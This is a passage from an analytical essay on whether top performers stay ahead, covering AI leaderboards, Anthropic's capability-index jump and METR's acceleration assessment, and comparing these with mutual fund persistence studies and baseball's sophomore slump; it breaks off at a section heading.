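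Checking a leaderboard every week also raises the chance of seeing a false leader at least once, because a 95% interval allows a 5% chance of error at each look. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for fixed benchmarks that a tester runs repeatedly. For each pair of models, its method keeps a running measure of the evidence that the first is better. If the first isn't better, the measure has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks. The method raises this threshold when it compares many pairs at once.

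They tested their method on ten models using the GSM8K mathematics problems. Nine of the 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking over all 20 runs, and every reversal was among three closely matched models. The method settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs and left the other four undecided. It applies to repeated runs on the same tasks, so it would need changes to handle Arena's votes, where the questions and opponents differ each week.

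*Arena AI Model ELO History*, a website that plots the ratings of leading models from launch onwards, is the nearest thing to a persistence study of Arena. It is meant to expose companies that quietly make a model worse after release, for example by running a cheaper, less precise version of it. But a rating can fall for other reasons. GPT-6 Astra's front-end rating fell by 33 points in its first ten weeks, and a lucky start, weak early opponents or a worse model could each have caused the drop. Sorting the votes by date and opponent would help to tell these causes apart. If the model had got worse, its results against the same opponents should have declined, whereas a lucky start would produce unusually good results for the first few days and steady results after that.

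## Whether a lab's jump above its own trend lasts

Arena's voters retest one model at a time, but someone following a lab also needs to know whether its next models will stay above its old trend. The best-documented case is Anthropic's. On the company's own capability index, Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, stood about 5.8 points above a straight line through Anthropic's earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, stood about 1.0 point above the same line.

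That line rises by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the old trend and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

### The index behind the jump

Anthropic adapted its index from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts test-takers and questions on one scale. In the version that Epoch AI describes in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

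1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. A program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match the scores on record. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the questions they share tie the scale together.

The Anthropic version (AECI) covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly private. Only a few benchmarks and models link the public data to the private benchmarks, so Anthropic warned in the Mythos Preview system card that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

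The model's own score was also imprecise, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Under the formula above, the information a question gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer, so a question that a model gets right 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information as one it gets right half the time. Anthropic called the error bars quite large and said its greatest uncertainty was which benchmarks to include.

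To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted two straight lines that meet at a chosen date and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It used only models that had set a new high on the index. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Only one model, Mythos Preview, comes after the later break. Because it came two months after Opus 4.6, a two-point error in its score would change the later slope by 12 points a year, about three-quarters of the earlier slope.

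### An outlier or a faster trend

Several people thought in April that the excess would fade. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, weighed four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large training run, new general skills at long tasks, and AI that had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. He found the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggested a model about five times as large, and a company can't keep increasing model size at that rate. A jump from a larger model brings future progress forward, and the old trend then catches up.

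The size of the jump also depended on which mean it was measured against. Todd reports that when outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale, Mythos Preview was about on the trend for all labs. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so some of its jump above its own trend may have been catching up.

The other possibility was that Anthropic had started to progress faster and would continue to. Anthropic did not know whether the steeper slope would last. It rejected the idea that AI had caused the steeper slope, because the staff involved said they had made the key advances without much help from the models of the time. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, since research also needs computing power.

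Opus 4.7 was a weak test of whether Mythos Preview was an outlier, though its score seemed to support that reading. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, noted that Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the trend line and attributed the excess of Mythos Preview to its size. But Opus 4.7 belonged to a smaller class of model, so its score shows that Anthropic's mid-sized models were on trend in April and is little evidence about the next large one. It also came only nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon for any help from that model to show up in its successor. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the slope calculation because it had not set a new high.

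A fairer test compares models within the same size class, large or mid-sized. The old trend line would have reached Mythos Preview's score in about mid-September, so if that model had only brought progress forward, no model on the old trend would have beaten it before then.

### From June to September

The mid-sized models took a while to catch up. Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, which came out on 28 May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released on 24 July, rated it no more capable overall than Fable 5, the large model then on general sale.

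The large models kept improving. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR found the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", though the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. A new large model beat Mythos Preview after two months rather than five, which is evidence against the idea of borrowed progress but doesn't show a faster trend.

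In September, Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. Size can't explain this gain, since Opus 5.5 was in the mid-sized class, not the largest. Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check on the trend. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

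METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth in AECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR allowed for still more uncertainty overall and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

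When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. One would also expect a lower ratio if part of Anthropic's gain was catching up with the field, as Todd suspected in April.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If 80% of the extra 0.9 in speed comes from AI, then AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in September that it saw no doubling due to AI.

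Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know there is stronger evidence but have to trust METR about which conclusion it supports.

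Earlier, Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the company's August risk report with the version METR saw. In public, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In private, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

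### Was it right to discount the April jump?

The possible explanations of the April jump predict different scores by October. The table gives all values relative to the old trend line, which rises 13.6 points a year.

| Explanation of the jump | Points above the old line, April 2026 | Points above the old line, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress brought forward | 5.8 | 0 |
| One-off step, then the old slope | 5.8 | 5.8 |
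| Slope 1.9 times the old one since October 2025 | 6.3 | 12.2 |

The last row shows that if the pace had doubled half a year earlier and stayed there, a model would have landed about where Mythos Preview did. The apparent jump may therefore only reflect that Mythos Preview was the first large model released after the pace changed. The agreement is partly circular, because METR's estimate of 1.9 uses Mythos Preview's score. The independent evidence comes from the later models, and it favours something more than a single step.

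*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues from METR's graph that progress has accelerated. The public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, with the old pace before and after it. That explanation no longer fit once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, and the estimated ratio rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

LessWrong user dprkay (2026) refitted the same graph several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. That fit puts Anthropic about 10 points above the old line by October 2026, compared with 12 under METR's steady slope. The two fits are hard to tell apart on the graph, but a year later they would differ by about six points, or five months of progress at the old rate. dprkay also suggested that the whole pattern might be noise, because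 the error bars are very big.

Anthropic's jump lasted, so a forecaster who had expected the lab to drop back to its old trend line would have been wrong. A forecaster who took the slope ratio of 4.3 at face value would have been more wrong. The April estimate of 1.86, from the break with more models after it, held up almost exactly. The highest April estimate shrank to less than half, as one would expect of a number that depended on one noisy score over two months.

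Some caution about the slope is still reasonable. METR's finding covers tasks with clear answers, one lab, and an index made mostly of that lab's private tests. A faster pace may also be hard to sustain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that each improvement uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so AI has to add more and more to researchers' output just to keep progress at the new rate. She nevertheless expects AI's help to grow fast enough to speed up progress further. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

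### Time horizons

A second measure, METR's 50% time horizon, could in principle have settled the question sooner. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model is expected to complete half the time. Testers run a model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fit a curve relating its success rate to how long the tasks take people. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

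Few tasks are long enough to test the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. On the day METR added Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

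*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, the interval for Mythos Preview covers almost ten months of progress, and the one for Opus 4.6 covers thirteen. A five-month lead is too small to detect with intervals that wide.

The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but that finding is also limited to verifiable tasks, those where a computer can check the answer.

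### Google's account, and an objection from real work

Google also had a model above its own trend, Gemini 4 Argon. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI, and credited Argon's score to more compute and more organisational investment. If that explanation is right, Google would need to keep spending to stay above its trend. Its next model, Carbon, scored well above Argon, so the company did not fall back. By the end of November, its lab chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, so the October explanation may already have been out of date.

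Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues more broadly that gains on benchmarks overstate gains in real work, whichever lab makes them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside those companies. For an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His estimated horizon for the best model on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

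METR had already conceded part of this, saying that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that time horizons across all economically valuable work probably span several orders of magnitude. Naam credits METR with working on the gap.

Naam lists three objections from critics: ECI may be the wrong index to extrapolate from, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two labs whose data he uses, and some real tasks may be impossible. The last could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold. If 15% of the tasks in a company's records can't be done by anyone, because the request is confused or the data is missing, a model has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80%. Its measured horizon would be very short even if it were good at all the tasks that can be done.

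In judging whether a jump lasts, the size of Naam's ratios matters less than whether they grow. If real work always lagged benchmarks by a factor of 33, a lab that doubled its pace on benchmarks would also double it on real work. Naam claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. That is only four months of data from one company, but it fits METR's finding that models lag on judgment, and it is a good reason to read "twice as fast" as applying only to checkable tasks.

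### Telling a step from a steeper slope

Epoch AI's April study has a method for testing whether a jump above trend lasts. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to earlier models' scores and rated each by how well it predicted later models left out of the fit. This penalises a curve that bends to fit one lucky score. Epoch then dropped the data points one at a time to see whether the best curve changed.

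On three of Epoch's four measures, two separate lines described the data best, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for the rest. The reasoning models had jumped and were also improving two to three times as fast, so a jump and a faster trend can occur together. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not determine the rate of improvement precisely. The fourth measure, built from a test that gives models five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

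How many later models a forecaster needs depends on the noise in each score. After a one-off step, the new models rise at the old slope from a higher starting point. After a change of slope, they rise faster. If k models, counting the one that jumped, come out at equal intervals of d years, and each score has noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of their slope is

σ / (d × √(k(k² − 1)/12)).

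Suppose a lab sets a new high every two months and its old slope is known to be 13.6 points a year. The table shows how many models after the jump are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a steeper slope at the 5% significance level.

| Noise in each score (standard deviation) | Later models needed if the slope doubled | Later models needed if it rose by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 4 |
| 2 points | 4 | 6 |
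| 4 points | 6 | 10 |

Todd advised watching the next one or two big releases. That is enough to detect a steeper trend only if the scores are precise and the slope has doubled. With two points of noise, detecting a doubled slope takes four more models, or eight months, and detecting a 50% increase takes a year. Anthropic released about four models at or near its frontier between June and November, which would explain why the public scores alone could still be consistent with a single jump.

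Unreleased models help in estimating the slope of a lab's trend, but less than one might expect from their number. Two of those on METR's graph share a date with a public model, and dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same model, so they add little information about the slope. Testing ten models instead of five over the same period cuts the slope's standard error by only about a fifth, while spreading five models over twice the period cuts it in half.

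## What mutual funds show about lasting performance

Few AI labs have released enough leading models to show how often one jump leads to another. Finance researchers have far more data on a similar question, and have studied for decades whether one year's best mutual funds beat their peers again the following year. A mutual fund pools many people's money and pays a manager to invest it, and the press ranks funds by past returns much as leaderboards rank models.

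### Hot hands

Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1993), in *Hot Hands in Mutual Funds*, studied 165 American growth funds from 1974 to 1988. They tested whether a fund that did better or worse than expected in one quarter continued to do so over the next two years. Each extra point of return in a quarter was followed by about 0.3 extra points over the next four quarters, but a third of that gain had disappeared by the end of the second year.

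That is a persistence of about 8% a quarter when spread over the four quarters. The five newcomers on Arena's front-end leaderboard kept about 80% of their differences over two months.

Performance persisted only weakly, but past returns still helped sort the funds. Each quarter, Hendricks and colleagues divided the funds into eight groups by recent return. When they ranked on the past year, the top group went on to beat the bottom group by 6 to 8% a year after adjusting for risk. Single-quarter rankings were noisier, and two-year rankings included results too old to matter. Most of the reliable evidence was about bad funds. The bottom group did significantly worse than the market benchmarks, but the top group beat the benchmarks by a margin small enough to be chance.

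### Funds that vanish from the data

One fund in the sample, 44 Wall Street, was in the bottom group in 45% of quarters and in the top group in 38%. A fund that takes big risks will often land in the top or bottom group, whether or not its manager has any skill. This becomes a problem for researchers when poorly performing funds close and their records disappear.

Suppose no fund manager has any skill. Each year, 100 cautious funds earn exactly the average return, and 100 risky funds each have equal odds of finishing ten points above or below it. If every fund that finishes below average closes, about 25 risky funds remain after two years, and all of them beat the average both times. A researcher who has only the survivors' records will conclude that winners always repeat, even though about half of the first year's winners lost in the second year.

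Brown and colleagues (1992) used numerical examples in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* to show that survivorship bias could be strong enough to produce all the persistence that researchers had reported. Hendricks and colleagues replied that they had kept each fund's returns up to the quarter before it closed, merged or changed its objective, and that the bias was not a material problem in their data.

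Survivorship can also hide persistence. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, found that funds usually disappeared after several bad years rather than one, so leaving them out removes repeat losers. This made persistence look weaker in his data. It also made the average fund look better, by 0.43% a year in five-year samples and about 1% a year in samples longer than fifteen years. The direction of the bias depends on why funds leave the data. The weekly Arena tables have similar omissions.

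### Where the winners' lead came from

*On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) is the most influential study of the question. It covers 1,892 American stock funds from 1962 to 1993, including the third that had closed by the end. On 1 January each year, Carhart ranked the funds by their previous year's return, divided them into tenths and followed each tenth for a year.

The top tenth of mutual funds beat the bottom tenth by 24 percentage points in the ranking year and by about 8 points the next year. About a third of the gap lasted, which looks like evidence of skill.

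Carhart then worked out how much of the 8 points an investor could have earned without a skilled manager. He compared the funds with four simple strategies: holding the whole market, favouring small companies, favouring companies with low share prices relative to their accounting value, and buying the stocks that had risen most over the past year. The last strategy relies on momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising for about another year. He also estimated the effect of the funds' fees and trading costs.

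| Percentage points a year | Top tenth against bottom tenth | Top tenth against second-worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in the year after ranking | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Explained by the simple strategies | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Explained by fees and trading costs | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Unexplained | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Momentum alone explained nearly half of the gap between the top and bottom tenths. Most of the winning managers had not pursued it deliberately. Among hundreds of funds, a few will happen to hold many of last year's best stocks, and they will probably do well for another year if they keep them. Funds that seemed to pursue momentum on purpose did worse after costs, because the strategy requires a lot of trading.

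Each year, more than 80% of the funds in the top tenth were new, compared with the 90% expected if the ranking were random. A year after the ranking, the differences in return had mostly disappeared, except that the worst funds still lagged.

Longer records predicted fund performance no better than a single year did, even though one year might seem too noisy to reveal skill. Carhart tested this by ranking funds on two, three, four and five years of returns. He also ranked them by how far they had beaten the four strategies over three years. The top tenth in that ranking had higher returns than the other tenths for the next five years, but its average lead over the strategies was only 0.03 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero.

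Poor performance lasted longer than good performance. When Carhart ranked funds on their three-year lead over the strategies, 17% of the top tenth stayed there in the next period, while 46% of the bottom tenth stayed at the bottom or disappeared. Costs are part of the reason, because a fund deducts its fee every year whatever the market does. The worst tenth by one-year return charged 1.92% a year, compared with about 1.1% for most funds. But the worst funds fell short by about twice their reported costs, and Carhart could not explain the rest.

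### Retests in later years

Carhart's result did not last either. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*, repeated his analysis and found that the persistence disappeared in years he had not studied. Markets may have changed, or the original estimate may have been partly lucky. Journals tend to publish strong results, so the winner's curse can inflate a published effect just as it can a top score.

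The most recent figures, which run to the end of 2025, come from S&P Dow Jones Indices. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues count how many American stock funds in the top quarter one year stay there in every following year. The company earns money from the indexes that passive funds track, so it has a financial interest in the result.

| Share still in the top quarter | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
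|---|---|---|---|---|
| 505 top funds of 2021 | 35.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 521 top funds of 2023 | 69.1% | 33.0% | | |
| Expected from chance alone | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The company attributes the lack of lasting success to luck. The zero at the end of the first row is weak evidence for that, because chance alone would have left only about two of the 505 funds. The two-year figures are harder to explain by luck. About 32 of the 2021 winners would have lasted two years by chance, but only two did, while the 2023 winners lasted five times as often as chance predicts.

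A likely explanation for both is that funds holding similar stocks win and lose together. American growth stocks fell hard in 2022 and recovered strongly in 2023, which would have reversed the order of many funds at once. The longer comparisons fit this explanation. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022, 49% were in the top quarter for 2023–2025, compared with 6% of the funds that had been in the top quarter.

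Among all domestic stock funds in these data, 23% of those in the bottom quarter for 2016–2020 merged or closed in the next five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. Only 5% of the bottom-quarter funds ranked in the bottom quarter again.

### Skill that investors' money dilutes

Berk and Green (2004) showed in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* that returns can stop persisting even when fund managers differ greatly in ability. A lack of persistence therefore doesn't imply that managers have little skill.

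In their model, each manager has a fixed ability to beat the market, which nobody can observe directly. Managing more money costs more per dollar, because a manager runs out of good ideas and large trades move prices. What investors can expect to earn above a passive benchmark is therefore

estimated ability − cost per dollar managed − fee.

If a fund's expected gain is positive, investors put in more money, which raises the cost per dollar until the expected gain falls to zero. If it is negative, they withdraw money until it rises back to zero.

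Investors estimate a fund manager's ability from past returns. After a fund's first year, they adjust their estimate by the difference between the actual and expected return, multiplied by the reliability of one year's return, as in the shrinkage rule for test scores. Each new year counts for less as the record lengthens, so money moves faster into and out of young funds.

Suppose a new fund charges 1% a year, its costs rise by 1 percentage point for every $100 million it manages, and investors think its manager can beat the market by 3 points before costs and fees. They will invest $200 million, where the expected gain over the market is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. The fund then beats the market by 10 points after costs and fees. If investors give that result a weight of 0.1, their estimate of the manager's ability rises from 3 points to 4, and the fund grows to $300 million. The expected gain for the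 next year is again 4 − 3 − 1 = 0.

Investors' best estimate is that one point of the manager's ten-point lead came from skill. The manager benefits from that point through fees, which rise from $2 million to $3 million a year, while investors who arrive after the good year gain nothing from it. Someone who looked only at returns would therefore see the whole lead disappear and attribute all of it to luck.

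An earlier version of the paper, Berk and Green (2002), fitted the model to data on flows and fund closures and estimated that 80% of managers had enough skill to earn back their fees. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles the changes in a fund's size that come from its own investment returns, and proposes another model.

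The dilution argument may also help explain why the worst funds stay bad. If investors are slow to leave, the funds stay too large for their managers' ability and keep underperforming. But the worst funds in Carhart's study were already small, averaging $77 million in assets, so dilution can hardly be the whole explanation.

### Skill measured in dollars

If inflows dilute percentage returns, the total money a manager's investments make is a better measure of skill. In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2014) multiplied each fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the fund's size. Their benchmark was the index funds Vanguard sold at the time, so it included only alternatives that investors could have bought.

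Peter Lynch's record at Fidelity's Magellan fund shows the difference between percentage returns and dollar gains. In his first five years, Lynch beat the benchmark by 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five, he beat it by 0.2% a month on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. His gains over the benchmark rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million, even though his percentage lead fell by nine-tenths, which looks like regression to the mean after a lucky start.

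Across about 6,000 funds, the average fund added $3.2 million a year, but only 43% of funds had a positive figure. A minority of large, successful funds raised the average. To see whether the gains lasted, Berk and van Binsbergen ranked funds by their confidence that each fund's past dollar gains were real, then followed them for periods of three to ten years. The top tenth was the best group over every period, adding around $2 million per fund each month.

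Fund size changes slowly, so a large fund tends to have large gains or losses for years, which could look like lasting skill. This is part of why it helps that the study also counted how often the top tenth of funds beat the bottom tenth. Without skill, the top tenth should win about half the time. It won often enough to rule out chance at almost every horizon.

After fees, the average fund's return was still within 0.03 percentage points a month of the benchmark, and there was little evidence that funds with higher returns for investors kept their lead. This is compatible with Carhart's results, even though the money that the best funds took from the markets persisted for a decade.

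### How far labs resemble funds

A fund's annual return is a new, noisy draw each year because prices move for reasons the manager cannot control. A released model's ability is mostly fixed, so a second test measures the same thing. The one-year gap between Carhart's funds shrank to a third of its size, but the gap between the oldest and best ImageNet models persisted in full on new images. Applying the discount from the fund studies to a model's score would therefore shrink the score far too much.

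A lab's next model is the closer equivalent of a fund's next year, and it could be better or worse than the last. But a lab carries over more than a fund does, because the new model can reuse the old one's code, training data and methods. A fund manager's good stock picks stop being bargains once other investors notice them and the price rises.

The biggest difference between funds and AI labs is how success affects later performance. More money makes it harder for a fund to keep performing well, but a lab can use extra revenue to pay for computing power and researchers, and extra users can supply training data. Google's spending before Gemini 4 Argon and the biggest labs' share of Arena data are examples. If success improves ability in this way, a lab's lead should last longer than a fund's, and might even grow.

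Other forces can erode a lab's lead. Serving more users takes computing power that the lab could otherwise use for research. Hendricks and colleagues suggested that successful funds might fade because rivals hire away their best analysts, the organisation becomes bloated, or people work less hard once they have a reputation. All three could happen at a lab. Rivals can also learn from a lab's published methods or its product.

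The lab in first place on the Artificial Analysis index changed twice within two weeks in the autumn of 2026, so any advantage from success is not strong enough to keep one lab in the lead. But the same three companies kept the top places, as one would expect if money and users help a lab stay in the leading group. We can't tell from these few weeks whether money and users do help, because the three companies were also the strongest before.

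Berk and Green's distinction between skill and returns applies to AI labs, since a lab's rank, like a fund's return to investors, can fall while its ability rises. But a fund's advantage shrinks because investors add money, whereas a lab usually loses rank because its rivals improve.

Carhart's way of dividing up a gain also works for labs. The equivalent of momentum is anything that lifts many models at once or suits one kind of model, such as a new training method that every lab has adopted or an index that gives more weight to coding. The funds that led in 2021 lost their places when the market turned, and Argon lost ground when Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Their earlier ranks may partly have reflected conditions that suited them. Before crediting a lab with lasting skill, a reader can ask how much of its gain came from the field's general progress, a larger training budget and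 the choice of tests.

Survivorship bias can distort leaderboards as it does fund databases, so a study of whether leading labs stay ahead has to include labs that were acquired, ran out of money or stopped competing at the frontier. Even with complete records, the study would be small. Carhart had 31 yearly rankings of several hundred funds each. With perhaps a dozen labs near the frontier, a table like the S&P scorecard would have about three labs in its top quarter, and one lab's good year would change the persistence rate by about 33 percentage points.

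## What athletes' second seasons and scoring streaks show

Sports have the long records that AI labs lack, and two beliefs among fans are relevant to leaderboards. One is the "sophomore slump" (a sophomore is a second-year student in the US), the belief that a newcomer who stars in the first season will do worse in the second. The other is the "hot hand", the belief that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. The slump seems to be ordinary regression to the mean, as researchers have long thought. They also long regarded the hot hand as an illusion, but they made a counting error that someone can easily repeat when counting how often a leading lab leads again.

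### Why a star newcomer declines

OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean* explains that selecting the players with the best first seasons selects partly for luck, which doesn't carry over. On average, those players will do worse the next season, even if every one of them is as good as before.

The economist Gary Smith points out in Pomona College Magazine (2013) that the best performers of a season tend to have done worse in both the season before and the season after. Galton found the same two-way pattern in families. Fans prefer to explain the later decline by the pressure of raised expectations or by opponents who have learned the newcomer's weaknesses, but neither explains the worse season before.

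The decline also appears within a single season. Mind Matters (2022) tracked the ten best hitters from the first half of the 2021 baseball season, ranked by OPS, a statistic that adds how often a player reaches base to how many bases each hit is worth. One tore a knee ligament. The other nine all did worse in the second half, and their average OPS fell from .969 to .806. The league average was about .730 that year, so they kept roughly a third of their lead over it. The best pitchers lost even more of theirs. Excluding one who hurt his arm, they gave up 2.08 earned runs per nine innings before the break and 3.83 after it, against a league average of about 4.3.

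How much of a lead a player keeps the next year depends on the statistic. Baseball Prospectus reported in 2003 that hitters' batting averages, the share of their at-bats that end in a hit, had a correlation of 0.49 from one year to the next. For isolated power, which counts only the extra bases from long hits, the correlation was 0.78. If the average hitter bats .270, a player who bats .340 should expect to bat about .304 the next year, and Baseball Prospectus put the odds of a decline for such a player above 90%. A hitter with the same 70-point lead in isolated power should keep about 55 points of it.

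Schall and Smith (2000), in *Do baseball players regress toward the mean?*, estimated correlations of this kind from earlier seasons and used them to shrink players' batting and pitching figures towards the mean. They found that this substantially improved the predictions.

Averaging more seasons makes the figures more reliable. If one season has a reliability of 0.49 and a player's ability stays the same, the average of four seasons has a reliability of 4 × 0.49 / (1 + 3 × 0.49), or 0.79. But Tango on Baseball notes that ability changes over several years, so the older seasons describe a slightly different player, and a lab's trend line has the same weakness.

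### Whether the second season is special

Newcomers could still have an extra slump on top of their ordinary decline. Dan Szymborski, who runs a system that projects players' future performance, checked for one in FanGraphs' *Sophomore Slumps Aren’t a Thing*. He measured performance in WAR, the number of games a player wins for the team beyond what an easily found replacement would. He compared the second seasons of 166 hitters who had at least two WAR in their first season with what his system had projected at the time. The system had no special penalty for second-year players.

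| First-season WAR | Hitters | First-season average | Projected second season | Actual second season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 26 | 5.13 | 3.54 | 3.71 |
| 3 to 4 | 44 | 3.50 | 2.51 | 2.30 |
| 2 to 3 | 96 | 2.41 | 1.79 | 1.90 |
| All | 166 | 3.12 | 2.26 | 2.29 |

The hitters lost about a quarter of their value, almost exactly as projected. The best group lost the most, 1.4 wins each, and the third group lost half a win. The gap between those two groups shrank from 2.7 wins to 1.8, about two-thirds of its original size. The 207 pitchers in the study fell from 2.31 wins to 1.71, slightly less than projected.

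Szymborski then looked at the declines his system projected for players with more experience. It projected an average drop of 0.86 wins for the rookies, 0.88 for second-year hitters, and between 0.73 and 0.92 for those in their third to fifth years. This suggests that a strong season is followed by about the same drop whenever it comes. The comparison uses projections for the more experienced players instead of their actual results, so it depends on the system's accuracy, but the system was accurate where he could check it.

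Kim, Kim and Kang found no sophomore slump in football either. In *Disproving the Sophomore Slump Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, they ranked 616 English Premier League players from 2014–15 to 2018–19 and compared second-year players with everyone else.

Szymborski says that slumps aren't real, meaning that nothing special causes them. The decline itself is real, and it looks larger in baseball because teams send struggling newcomers back to the minor leagues. The players who complete a first season therefore include a disproportionate number who were lucky.

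Some players improve even when a group declines on average. The Hardball Times' *The Sophomore Slump* lists Rookie of the Year winners who did better in their second season by Win Shares, another measure of a player's contribution. Dwight Gooden went from 18 to 33 and Cal Ripken Jr. from 23 to 35.

Earlier records help tell the two kinds apart. Joe Charboneau won the award in 1980, hurt his back the following spring and never hit well in the major leagues again. Injury had much to do with it, but Szymborski's system, run on Charboneau's minor-league results, projected only a decent hitter. Baseball Reference's *Sophomore slump* describes Duffy, who did better for the Pittsburgh Pirates in 2005 than his minor-league record suggested and declined in 2006. People who judged him on 2005 alone could call that a slump.

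A model that draws attention by ranking first on a leaderboard resembles a star newcomer, in that people noticed it because of a high score. The closest thing it has to a minor-league record is its results on other tests and the results of the lab's earlier models. Szymborski's comparison also applies to models. If a new model's rating falls in its first months, but older models that once had an equally high rating on equally few votes fell just as far, the fall is no evidence that the company has made the model worse.

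### Eighteen batters in 1970

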